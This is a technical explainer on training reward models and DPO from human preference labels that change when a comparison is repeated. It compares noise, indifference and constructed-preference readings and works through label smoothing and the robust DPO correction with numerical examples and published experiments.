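# Training reward models on preference labels that change when the question is repeated

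## Why one annotator gives two answers, and three ways to read it

Developers train chat assistants partly on human comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and picks the better one. The recorded choice is called a preference label. The developers use many thousands of these labels to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

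An annotator who is shown the same pair of responses again a few days later will often pick the other one. How training should use the two contradictory labels depends on why they differ. The annotator may have made a mistake. The two responses may be about equally good, so the choice mattered little. Or the annotator may have had no preference before being asked, and formed one each time from whatever was on their mind.

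### From choices to scores

The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring A to B depend on the two rewards, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / [exp r(A) + exp r(B)] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)), which turns any number into a probability. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward margin. A margin of 0 gives each response an even chance of being preferred, a margin of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a margin of 3 gives it 95%. The probability depends only on the margin, so adding ten points to both scores leaves it unchanged.

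Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard way to fit the scores. Each labelled pair carries a penalty, the cross-entropy loss, and training looks for the scores with the lowest average penalty:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, which gives A a 0.73 probability of being preferred. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the annotator chooses A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the annotator chooses B. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score margin equals the probability the model gave to the answer the annotator didn't choose, which is 0.73 after a label for B and 0.27 after a label for A. The unexpected label therefore moves the scores nearly three times as much as the expected one, which helps if the label is right but does harm if the annotator made a mistake.

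Suppose the data hold many labels for one pair, and a share q of them favours A. The loss is lowest at a margin of log(q/(1 − q)), which is 0 for an even split and 1.39 for an 80% share. At 100% the loss has no minimum, so the margin keeps growing until something else in the training stops it. The loss therefore turns how often an answer appears into a difference between scores, regardless of why the answer is frequent. Preference datasets often hold only one label per pair, but the same arithmetic works across similar pairs.

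The method that Rafailov's team proposed, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model. It starts from the usual aim of RLHF, which is to raise the reward while keeping the trained model π close to the model π₀ it started from. A constant β sets the price of moving away. For any given reward, the best π has a known form: the probability of a response y is its old probability π₀(y), multiplied by exp(r(y)/β) and rescaled so that the total is 1. Turning this equation round gives the reward in terms of the model, r(y) = β log[π(y)/π₀(y)], plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so the prompt term cancels, and the loss becomes

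loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

A contradictory label now acts on the language model directly. With β at 0.1, an 80% share corresponds to a margin of 1.39, which multiplies the odds of A against B by about a million (4 to the tenth power) relative to the starting model. This is less extreme than it sounds, because the probability of a whole response is a product over hundreds of words. Still, it matters a good deal whether 80% is the right figure to learn.

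### How often people agree with themselves

Retest agreement is the share of pairs on which the same annotator makes the same choice the second time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports 68% retest agreement for people who judged pairs of chatbot responses again after three days. Random choice would produce 50%, so 68% is a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect consistency.

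Papers usually report agreement between different annotators rather than retest agreement, which measures how often one annotator gives the same answer when a question is repeated. Two people with firm, opposite tastes always repeat their own answers but never agree with each other. If two people share a taste but each slips on one answer in five, each has a retest agreement of 68%, and they also agree with each other 68% of the time. Differences between people can explain why annotators disagree with one another more than with themselves, but not why anyone's retest agreement is below 100%.

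In *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues had sixteen crowdworkers label 50 items in each of four language tasks, such as spotting offensive posts, and label them again two weeks later. The workers matched their own earlier answers 74.2% of the time and one another's 66.7% of the time. Individual self-agreement ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%, so the inconsistency did not come from a few careless workers. The researchers chose hard items that earlier annotators had disagreed about, and ordinary items would presumably give higher figures. Little published work exists to check this. In an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, Abercrombie's team found 56 that reported retest agreement. Most of those that gave the interval had repeated the items within one session, when an annotator may remember the first answer.

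Moral choices between two options show similar instability. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The 404 participants in the analysis completed three to five sessions. The same six cases appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. Someone who departs from it 20% of the time, independently on each occasion, gives matching answers on two occasions 68% of the time. In an earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), only 5 of 52 participants answered every repeated scenario consistently, and answers were less stable for controversial scenarios than for uncontroversial ones.

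### Three readings of a changed answer

On the noise reading, the annotator has a stable preference and the inconsistent label misreports it. This plainly fits some comparisons, such as an example in *CleanRM* (2026), a method for training reward models on faulty feedback. The request is to reschedule to 10 AM, and one response keeps that time while the other changes it to 2 PM. An annotator who picks the wrong time has probably misread something. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) state the assumption formally in *Provably Robust DPO*. The recorded label is the true preference, reversed with probability ε, where ε is called the flip rate and lies between 0 and one half. They use one flip rate for all pairs, while *CleanRM* lets it vary from sample to sample.

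Errors of this kind add to the randomness already in Bradley-Terry. Under Bradley-Terry, the chance of picking the lower-scoring response shrinks towards zero as the margin grows, but there is no reason to expect slips of the hand to become rarer too. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) allowed for such errors in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they trained game-playing and simulated-robot agents on human comparisons of short clips. They assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95% however far apart the rewards are. The simulated annotators in *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of training, likewise have separate settings for Bradley-Terry randomness and flipped answers.

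On the indifference reading, the annotator finds the two responses equally good. Either label is then correct, and the two look contradictory only because the annotator had to pick a winner. In *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, the economists Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) formalize this as a person who ranks all the options, with ties allowed, and varies the choice only among those tied for best. They warn that this condition is easy to satisfy. Somebody who picks x over y 99 times in 100 satisfies it, just like somebody who picks x half the time, although the rare choice of y looks much more like a mistake or a change of mood.

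Indecision differs from indifference in that the annotator cannot rank the responses at all, even as equals. When the form requires a choice, an indecisive annotator may alternate between the responses, as an indifferent one does.

On the construction reading, annotators form a preference when asked, so there was no stored preference for the label to report or misreport. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, bring this idea into RLHF from psychology and survey research, as part of a taxonomy of what annotation responses contain. They draw on the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued in 1995 that people build preferences when asked for them, from whichever considerations seem relevant. They also cite the political scientist John Zaller, who in 1992 described a person's view of a political topic as a range of considerations, which each answer samples according to what is salient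 at the time.

For example, a user might ask whether to leave a secure job and train as a nurse. Response A is encouraging and lists the first steps, while Response B focuses on the lost income. An annotator who is thinking of the user's hopes picks A. A week later, the same annotator has an unpaid bill to deal with and picks B. Both choices are sincere, and neither is a mistaken version of the other.

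Some annotators have no view and pick a response only because the task requires it. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. The idea goes back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers on several political issues at different times were only weakly related. In both a non-attitude and a constructed preference, the annotator had no preference before the question, but a constructed preference reveals something the annotator cares about. Non-attitudes will tend to look like indifference in the labels, since both produce a nearly even split. The two should be handled differently, because indifference is a judgment that the responses are equally good, which is worth teaching a reward model, while a non-attitude contains no such judgment.

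### One rate, three explanations

Suppose a retest agreement of 68% is all that anybody knows. At least three models of the annotator produce it exactly.

In the flip model, the annotator truly prefers one response in every pair, and each label is reversed with probability 0.20. Two labels for the same pair match if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

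In the coin-toss model, 64% of pairs are ties, and the annotator picks a response at random. On the other 36%, the annotator prefers one response and picks it every time. The annotator's two answers match on half of the ties and all of the other pairs, so the overall agreement rate is 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.36 = 0.68.

In the consideration model, each answer depends on which consideration comes to mind. Suppose the annotator thinks of the user's hopes 80% of the time and the lost income 20% of the time, and that every other pair has a similar 80–20 split. The probability that the annotator picks the same response twice is then 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, the same as before.

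Further repetition does something to isolate the coin-toss model, though it takes longer than one might expect:

| Model | Two answers match | Three all match | Four all match | Ten all match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 68% | 52% | 41.1% | 10.7% |
| Coin-toss | 68% | 52% | 44.0% | 36.1% |
| Consideration | 68% | 52% | 41.1% | 10.7% |

The rates are equal at three answers because three answers to a two-way question either all agree or exactly one differs, so the matching rate for two determines the matching rate for three. A fourth answer does add information, but telling 41% from 44% takes many pairs. Ten answers make the difference obvious, but few annotators would answer the same question ten times, and those who did might start answering from memory.

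No statistical method can distinguish the flip model from the consideration model using repeated answers to the nursing question, however many there are. In both models, each answer is independent and has a 0.8 probability of being A, so both give the same probability of k A answers out of n: C(n,k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(n−k).

The weak point of this argument is its assumption that an annotator's repeated answers are independent. If a consideration stays in mind for an hour, answers ten minutes apart should match more often than answers a week apart. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies in which agreement fell as the interval grew. But the flip model would produce the same decline if annotators remembered their first answer at short intervals and forgot it at longer ones.

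The two models disagree about what a reward model should learn. In the flip model, the annotator certainly prefers A but chooses it only 80% of the time because 20% of the labels are errors. Correcting for those errors gives (0.8 − 0.2)/(1 − 2 × 0.2) = 1. The same correction is wrong under the consideration model, because it turns an annotator who favours encouragement four times out of five into one who always favours it, and removes the worry about income from the training signal. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that when somebody chooses A in 75% of contexts, the 75% can be a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They make an exception for non-attitudes and for variation that follows the wording or order of presentation, which a model should not learn.

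Abercrombie's team tried to infer causes from agreement rates. They proposed that items with high self-agreement and low agreement between people are subjective, and that items low on both are ambiguous, difficult or poorly annotated. To test this, two researchers read the items and sorted them into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. Their classifications were not significantly related to the agreement rates (p = 0.26), and on two of the four tasks the researchers barely agreed with each other beyond chance. The experiment was small, but it doesn't support using agreement rates alone to diagnose why an answer changed.

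### Observations that could tell the readings apart

The simplest addition is a button for "equally good". If the coin-toss model is right, annotators should press it on about 64% of pairs, and their remaining choices should become almost perfectly repeatable. If the flip model is right, they should almost never press it. However, a single button mixes indifference with indecision. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used separate buttons for clips that were equally good and clips the annotator could not compare. They trained on the ties with a target of one half and left out the incomparable pairs. Economists have tried to solve the same problem by letting people choose several options at once, but *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) still describes separating strict preference, indifference and indecisiveness as a challenging task.

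Another way to test whether two responses are equal is to improve one slightly. If A and B are equal, any improvement to A, however small, should make it the winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates this with Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but a slightly improved legal career does not seem better than the musical one either, so the two were never equal. Ok and Tserenjigmid make a similar argument using choices. Suppose somebody picks x and y equally often, and x and z equally often, but always picks y over z. Indecision about x explains this pattern, but indifference cannot, because x would have to equal both y and z, which are not equal to each other.

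For chatbot responses, the improvement might be one more useful detail in A. Under the indifference reading, the even split should turn into a steady preference for the improved A, and under indecision it should barely move. The detail must be big enough to notice, so researchers should first confirm that annotators reliably prefer the improved A to the original. Philosophers disagree about what a split that barely moves means. Some, including John Broome, hold that either one response is better or the two are equal, but that it is indeterminate which. Ruth Chang holds that the options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. On either view, the annotator's answers don't justify recording an exact tie in the training data.

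Varying the wording can help distinguish the two models that repetition alone cannot. Suppose two wordings of the question mean the same thing, but one reminds the annotator of the user's hopes. A wins 95% of the time under that wording and 65% under the other, so its overall share is still 80%. Two answers to the same wording match 72.5% of the time on average, while answers to different wordings match only 63.5% of the time. The flip model predicts 68% in both cases.

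Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) found in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that the wording of a question can steer choices. They had people compare short routes of a vehicle that loses a point per move, gains one per coin and gains 50 at the goal. A person can judge a route by the points it collected or by how good its decisions were, and for some pairs the two standards favour different routes. Changing only the question moved choices towards the standard the researchers wanted, though the effect was significant only for some standards and settings. The points never changed, so participants had a fixed scale of value and applied it differently. A wording effect therefore does not prove that people lack stable values. Finding no wording effect would not settle much either, because a consideration may come from the annotator's mood rather than the question.

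Stated strength also helps distinguish the three readings, if annotators can mark a response as "much better" or "slightly better". If all pairs had the same flip rate, both kinds of label would change equally often. If near-ties are the cause, the changes should be concentrated among the "slightly better" labels. The construction reading also allows an annotator to answer "A is much better" one day and "B is much better" the next, which near-ties would not explain. Keswani and colleagues did not ask for strength, but they used each person's other answers to estimate how close a given kidney case was for that person. Answers were less stable on the closer cases, which counts against a single flip rate. This does not decide between near-ties and construction, because the cases with the most trade-offs had four features favouring each patient, so they were both close and full of competing considerations.

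The order of the answers can show a lasting change of mind, which none of the three readings covers. Such a change would appear as a run of A followed by a run of B, rather than an alternation. For some of Keswani's participants, the change came as they considered fewer features in later sessions, while others varied without any such trend.

A dataset with one forced choice per pair contains none of these observations, so a developer who trains on it has to choose a remedy before knowing the cause. Each remedy therefore assumes a cause, and evaluating it requires identifying that assumption and what the reward model learns when it is false.

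## Label smoothing and robust DPO, which assume one error rate for all labels

The simplest remedies treat label changes as noise and assume that every label in the dataset has the same flip rate ε. Conservative DPO does this with label smoothing, an older technique for training classifiers. Robust DPO uses a statistical correction. Developers choose either method when they suspect noisy labels, but with the same data and the same ε, smoothing moves the model's predictions towards an even split, while the correction moves them away from it.

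### Deriving the two losses

Let m be the reward margin of the recorded winner over the recorded loser. In DPO, m includes the factor β. The plain loss is L(m) = −log σ(m), and L(−m) is the loss for the same pair with the opposite label. If the annotator's true choice follows the Bradley-Terry model, and an error then reverses it with probability ε, the recorded label has probability

(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)

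The exact loss under random flips is minus the logarithm of this expression. Christiano and colleagues used a loss of this kind in 2017, allowing for a 10% chance of a random answer. This corresponds to ε = 0.05, because a random answer reverses the true choice only half the time.

Eric Mitchell, a co-author of DPO, proposed a simpler loss in a 2023 note. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues derive it from the exact loss using Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

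smoothed loss = (1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m)

The label-smoothed loss is an upper bound on the exact loss. It lowers the training target for the recorded winner from 1 to 1 − ε and raises the target for the loser from 0 to ε.

The correction starts from a different requirement: the loss on noisy labels should equal, on average, the plain loss on the true labels. Call the unknown loss ℓ. If the true choice has margin m, the dataset contains that choice with probability 1 − ε and its reverse with probability ε. Requiring the right average for both possible true choices gives two equations:

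(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m) = L(m)

(1 − ε)ℓ(−m) + εℓ(m) = L(−m)

Multiplying the top equation by 1 − ε and the bottom one by ε, then subtracting, eliminates ℓ(−m) and leaves

corrected loss ℓ(m) = [(1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

This is the robust DPO loss, and its defining property is the paper's unbiasedness lemma. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues used the same construction in 2013 for two-class classification with noisy labels. For example, at a margin of 2, the plain loss is 0.13 for the true label and 2.13 for the reversed one. With ε = 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.54 for the true label and 2.79 for the reversed one. If 80% of labels are correct and 20% are reversed, the corrected loss averages 0.13, which equals the plain loss on the true label.

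Both formulas become easier to compare with one identity. Since σ(m)/σ(−m) = exp(m), the loss for the opposite label is L(−m) = L(m) + m. Substituting this gives

smoothed loss = L(m) + εm

corrected loss = L(m) − [ε/(1 − 2ε)]m

For each unit of margin, label smoothing therefore adds a fixed amount to the loss (0.20 at ε = 0.2), while robust DPO subtracts a fixed amount (0.33 at the same ε).

### A pair on which A wins 80% of judgments

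Suppose repeated judgments favour A 80% of the time and the developer sets ε to 0.2. The plain loss fits a probability of 0.80. Smoothing replaces the observed share q with (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q), which is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. *Enhancing Language Model Alignment* (Huang, Sharma and Mao, 2024) proves this result for smoothed losses in general. The correction replaces q with (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.6/0.6 = 1.00.

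The gradients of the two methods differ in the same way during training. A label's weight is how strongly it pushes the margin towards the recorded winner. For plain DPO this weight is 1 − σ(m). Smoothing subtracts ε from it, and the correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε). The table gives the weights when A's scaled margin over B is 2, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.88 that A is preferred.

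| 80% of labels favour A, ε = 0.2 | Plain DPO | Smoothing | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted probability of A | 0.80 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Margin at the optimum | 1.39 | 0.75 | infinite |
| Push towards A from a label for A | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 |
| Push towards B from a label for B | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| Average push towards A | −0.08 | −0.20 | 0.12 |

Under smoothing, even a label for A now pushes the model away from A, because the margin is above 1.39, the point past which smoothing no longer increases it. Under the correction, the same label pushes towards A almost four times as hard as in plain DPO. A label for B also pushes harder under the correction, so each mistaken label does more damage. The correction's average push over both kinds of label is 0.12, the same as plain DPO would apply if every label favoured A.

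If the annotator always prefers A and slips 20% of the time, the right answer is 1.00. Smoothing gives 0.68, which is further off than the plain loss, because it mixes another 20% of flips into labels that already contain 20%. (This annotator's retest agreement is also 0.68, since both numbers are the chance that, of two independent 20% slips, both happen or neither does.) The exact loss, which smoothing only bounds, also has its optimum at 1.00.

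The corrected preference can still be uncertain. If the annotator truly favours A 90% of the time, flipping 20% of the labels lowers the observed share to 74%, and correcting for that rate restores it to 90%. The correction removes only the assumed errors and treats the remaining inconsistency as Bradley-Terry randomness. The result therefore depends on how much of the inconsistency the developer attributes to error.

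Smoothing may help even when the labels contain no errors. Huang's team treat each label as a random draw from the true preference probability p, and calculate how far the gradient from one label lies from the average gradient over many. Without smoothing, the gradient is right on average but varies a lot from label to label. Smoothing reduces this variation, but a smoothing level of one half also removes all information about which response won. The expected squared distance is smallest at a level of 2p(1 − p), which is 0.32 when p is 80%. Huang's team also simulated logistic regressions with few examples per parameter, such as 50 examples in 20 dimensions. There, a related rule that smooths by the smaller of p and 1 − p gave a lower average test loss than no smoothing. The rule requires each example's true p, which no developer knows. Still, the simulations support smoothing as protection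 against overfitting a small dataset, which is a better justification than noise correction.

### When the corrected loss has no finite optimum

For a pair with observed share q and margin m, the average corrected loss is tL(m) + (1 − t)L(−m), where t = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε) is the corrected share. When q is between ε and 1 − ε, t is between 0 and 1, and the loss has its minimum at a finite margin. When q = 1 − ε, t equals 1, and the loss approaches but never reaches zero as the margin grows.

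When the share of labels favouring A exceeds 1 − ε, t exceeds 1 and the coefficient of L(−m) turns negative. At large margins L(−m) grows roughly in proportion to m, so the total loss falls without limit. If all labels favour A and ε is 0.2, t is 1.33, and each additional unit of margin eventually lowers the loss by about 0.33. Plain DPO also has no finite optimum when every label agrees, but its gradient shrinks toward zero as the margin grows, while the size of the corrected gradient never drops below 0.33 in this example.

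Shares above 1 − ε are common even when the flip model is correct. If an annotator with a firm preference and a 20% error rate answers the same question five times, all five answers will be correct 33% of the time. Preference datasets usually have only one label per pair, in which case the observed share is always 100%. If the model could fit each of these pairs separately, the corrected loss would drive every margin to infinity in the direction of the label, even when the label is wrong.

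Shared parameters limit how large the margins grow. A reward model that scores similar pairs similarly has to compromise between their labels, and across many pairs the bad labels offset some of the good ones. Stopping early also helps. These protections should be weaker for a large language model trained for many passes over a small dataset, because it can more easily memorize individual pairs. *Provably Robust DPO* rules out unbounded margins in its theory by assuming bounded parameters. The exact loss is safer because it can never fall below −log(1 − ε) per label, so its gradient fades as the margin grows, although it has no finite optimum above 1 − ε either.

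### The price of correcting

The paper's error bound shows how many extra labels the correction needs. It is simplest for a log-linear model, in which a response's score is a weighted sum of d fixed features and training fits only the weights. With n labels, the distance between the fitted and true weights is, with high probability, at most of the order of

[1/(γβ(1 − 2ε))] × √(d/n)

Here γ is the logistic function's smallest slope over the permitted range of margins. It shrinks exponentially as that range widens, so the size of the bound depends a good deal on the assumption that margins are bounded. The distance measure gives more weight to directions in which the responses in the data differ.

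Flipped labels increase the bound on the weight error by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, so keeping it the same takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as with no flips. This is 1.6 times as many at ε = 0.1, 2.8 times at 0.2 and 25 times at 0.4. At ε = 0.5 the labels are pure noise and no amount of data is enough. If the starting model's responses cover the features well, the same factor also appears in the bound on how much average reward the trained model loses compared with the best possible one. For neural networks, the bound on the weight error includes a term that more data does not remove.

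The theorem gives a bound only for the corrected loss with the right ε. It gives none for smoothing or plain DPO on noisy labels, so experiments are needed to show whether the correction works better in practice.

### Experiments with artificial flips

Ray Chowdhury's team tested the losses on a task that fit the flip model almost perfectly. GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, was given the first 20 tokens of IMDb film reviews and trained to continue them positively. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The team generated four continuations for each opening, formed all six pairs, and kept those whose true rewards differed by more than 0.1. This left 10,000 pairs for training and 2,000 for evaluation. They then reversed each label with probability 0.4 and trained for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs, or 1.6 passes over the data. Besides DPO, they tried training a reward model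 and then optimizing against it with reinforcement learning. The table shows the average true reward of the generated reviews.

| Training route | Clean labels, plain loss | 40% flipped, plain loss | 40% flipped, smoothing | 40% flipped, correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The correction did best in both DPO and the two-stage route. Smoothing did worse than the plain loss in DPO but better in the two-stage route, although the paper describes the two sets of results as similar. The paper also cites Wang and colleagues, who found in 2024 that smoothing a reward model's labels improved RLHF on noisy data. This suggests that smoothing's poor results in DPO may not apply to reward models.

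These results show that the correction can work when its assumptions hold, but not that human preference labels meet those assumptions. Removing pairs with similar scores eliminated the near-ties on which people most often change their answers, and left only pairs with a definite winner.

Their other experiment used Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, which contains human comparisons of chatbot responses. The researchers added no noise, and the real flip rate was unknown. They tried the correction with ε at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, found the best test accuracy at 0.1, and used that value for smoothing too. Another language model judged each trained model's responses against the ones annotators had preferred. For GPT-2 Large, the win rate improved on the starting model's by 22.2% with plain DPO, 18.3% with smoothing and 24.3% with the correction. For Llama-2-7B, the figures were 45.8%,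 39.2% and 51.2%. The paper gives no error bars for these results, and smoothing might have done better with a value chosen for it. ε controls the size of the margin bonus, so a value can improve training for reasons unrelated to how many labels are wrong, and the best setting of 0.1 is therefore not a measurement of annotator error.

A newer comparison found the same order. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, with 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels flipped at random. They gave smoothing and the correction the true flip rate. A separate reward model compared each trained model's responses with those of a DPO model trained on the unflipped labels, so a score of 50% means equal quality. Each figure is an average over three runs.

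| Labels flipped | Plain DPO | Smoothing | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% |

The correction recovered about 85% of the lost quality at a flip rate of 10%, 59% at 20% and 35% at 30%. This decline is expected from the factor 1/(1 − 2ε) when the number of labels is fixed. Smoothing lowered the score at every flip rate. Two methods that treat pairs individually, instead of assuming a single known ε, averaged about 54%.

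The same researchers also ran simulations with a linear preference model, in which the direction of the fitted weights determines which response scores higher and their length determines by how much. Averaged over flip rates of 10% to 40%, the relative error of the weights was 0.632 for plain DPO and 0.406 with the correction, while the error in direction was 0.383 for both. The correction therefore made the size of the margins more accurate but barely changed the ranking of responses.

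A uniform flip rate below one half brings every preference closer to an even split without reversing any. A response that wins 90% of true choices still wins 74% of recorded ones at a flip rate of ε = 0.2. Given enough data, a plain reward model would rank the responses correctly but underestimate the differences between their rewards.

The correction still improved the language models because margins in DPO determine how far the model moves from its starting point. Part of the gain may also come from faster training. The correction increases the push from every label, and Ray Chowdhury's team report that their corrected models approached the best reward much sooner. Both language-model experiments with artificial flips gave the compared methods the same training budget, which would favour a loss that trains the model faster. A fairer test would give plain DPO and smoothing their own best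 learning rates and numbers of steps.

In the simulations, the correction also increased the error when no labels were flipped. The relative error was 0.162 for plain DPO, 0.445 for the correction, and 0.311 for a version of the exact loss, which the statistician John Copas studied in 1988. When only clear-cut comparisons contained flips, the error in direction was 0.093 for the exact loss, 0.147 for the correction, and 0.150 for plain DPO. A label that contradicts a large margin has more effect than any other label under the correction, but little effect under the exact loss, which treats it as a probable mistake.

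### The same name for opposite formulas

Some papers print the smoothed loss under the name "robust DPO", so results for that method need checking against the formula. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the rDPO loss as (1 − ε) times the loss for the recorded label plus ε times the loss for the reversed label, which is the formula for smoothing. It reports that rDPO slightly outperformed DPO on AlpacaEval 2, with length-controlled win rates of 47.8% and 46.8% for a Llama-3 model. Given the printed formula, it is unclear whether this result supports the correction or smoothing. The paper also reports results for R-DPO, an unrelated method.

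The correct formula has a minus sign between its two terms and a denominator of 1 − 2ε, as in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The two terms must also contain different losses. *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm* (Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues, 2025) gives the correct formula for ordinary DPO. But in its extension to DPO with scores for individual segments of a response, the printed formula has the same loss in both terms, so the factors cancel and leave the uncorrected loss.

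In 2024, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, described one argument, label_smoothing, that sets the rate for both losses. The current manual page, *DPO Trainer*, still lists label_smoothing as the flip probability in the robust loss. A training log that records only "label_smoothing = 0.1" could therefore come from a run that penalized the margin or one that rewarded it. The loss type, either the default "sigmoid" or "robust", shows which loss the run used.

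### What the correction needs from the annotator

The correction assumes that each label has a true preference behind it. The next table applies ε = 0.2 to the three models of an annotator with 68% retest agreement and shows the probability of A that each loss would fit with unlimited repeated labels.

| Annotator | Share of labels for A | Preference to learn | Plain | Smoothing | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
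| Flip model | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Coin-toss model, tied pair | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Coin-toss model, firm preference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00, with no lower limit on the loss |
| Consideration model | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

Robust DPO's correction is justified only under the flip model. Under the consideration model, the plain loss learns the right preference. The correction removes the annotator's real concern about lost income, and label smoothing makes the preference weaker than it is.

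Ties look harmless in the table because the table assumes unlimited labels. With one label per pair, a tie appears in the data as a win for whichever response the annotator happened to pick, and the robust DPO correction adds a bonus for widening the margin in that response's favour. Smoothing at ε = 0.2 stops rewarding a wider margin once it reaches 1.39. A developer who suspects many ties and has only single labels would therefore do less damage with smoothing than with the correction, though neither method can represent a tie. Soft labels can, because they train the model towards the observed share of repeated judgments that favour each response.

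The flips must also be independent of everything else that affects the responses. If annotators tend to choose the wrong answer when it is longer, the errors consistently favour length, and averaging over many pairs doesn't cancel them. Luo's team simulated flips tied to a feature unrelated to the true preference. The error in direction was 0.591 for plain DPO and 0.592 for the correction, so the correction did not reduce the feature's false influence. The extreme case is an attacker who chooses which labels to reverse, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) designs separate defences for it. A single rate also excludes annotators who make more mistakes on hard pairs than on easy ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) points out that ε in conservative DPO is a setting unrelated to the individual sample.

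### Why retest data do not supply ε

The correction also needs a value for ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that 0.05 to 0.2 covers most real annotation noise, but results vary widely within that range. For the 80% pair, the correction fits a probability of 0.83 when ε is 0.05 and 1.00 when ε is 0.2. The bonus per unit of margin is six times as large at 0.2 as at 0.05.

Asking annotators the same questions twice seems like an obvious way to measure the rate. Under the flip model, retest agreement R equals (1 − ε)² + ε². Solving for ε gives

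ε = [1 − √(2R − 1)]/2

An agreement of 68% gives ε = 0.2. The calculation is easy, but it can be wrong in either direction.

Estimating the error rate ε from retest agreement misses mistakes that annotators repeat. An annotator who doesn't know that a medical answer is false will probably prefer it both times, and the two wrong labels count as agreement. Suppose annotators have a lasting misconception about 10% of pairs and also slip at random on 5% of all answers. Their retest agreement is 90.5%, which implies an ε of 0.05, but 14% of their labels are wrong.

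The calculation also counts ordinary Bradley-Terry randomness as error. Suppose the annotator's true choices favour A with probability p, and flips at rate ε come on top. Retest agreement then satisfies

√(2R − 1) = (1 − 2ε) × |2p − 1|

A retest measures only the product on the right, so a high flip rate with firm preferences looks the same as a low flip rate with weak ones. An agreement of 68% makes the product 0.6, which fits ε = 0.2 with p = 1, ε = 0.1 with p = 0.875, and ε = 0 with p = 0.8, where there are no errors to correct. As with the flip and consideration models, further repetition cannot distinguish these cases.

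*Provably Robust DPO* treats the error rate ε as known in its theory and recommends tuning it by cross-validation in practice. Tuning finds a value with which the model predicts held-out labels well, but those labels contain the same repeated mistakes as the training labels, so tuning can't reveal them.

A developer could get a better estimate of the error rate from pairs with an obvious right answer, such as the request to reschedule a meeting to 10 AM. These pairs should have almost no Bradley-Terry randomness, and the developer can count mistakes directly, including repeated ones. But the rate probably wouldn't apply to the rest of the dataset, because annotators are unlikely to make mistakes equally often on easy and difficult pairs.

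## Error rates that vary with the pair or the annotator

A single flip rate implies that annotators err as often on obvious comparisons as on close ones. In the retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 34 of the 46 choices they had first marked "much better" (73.9%), but only 17 of the 29 they had marked "slightly better" (58.6%). Under the flip model, these figures correspond to flip rates of about 0.15 and 0.29.

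The overall agreement of 68% implies an error rate of 0.20, which is wrong for both groups. If flips explain all the changes, the robust DPO correction with ε = 0.2 fits a probability of 0.85 to the slight preferences, where the correct probability is 1. For the strong preferences, 85% of labels are correct, which is more than the 80% the correction allows for, so the loss on these pairs has no lower bound.

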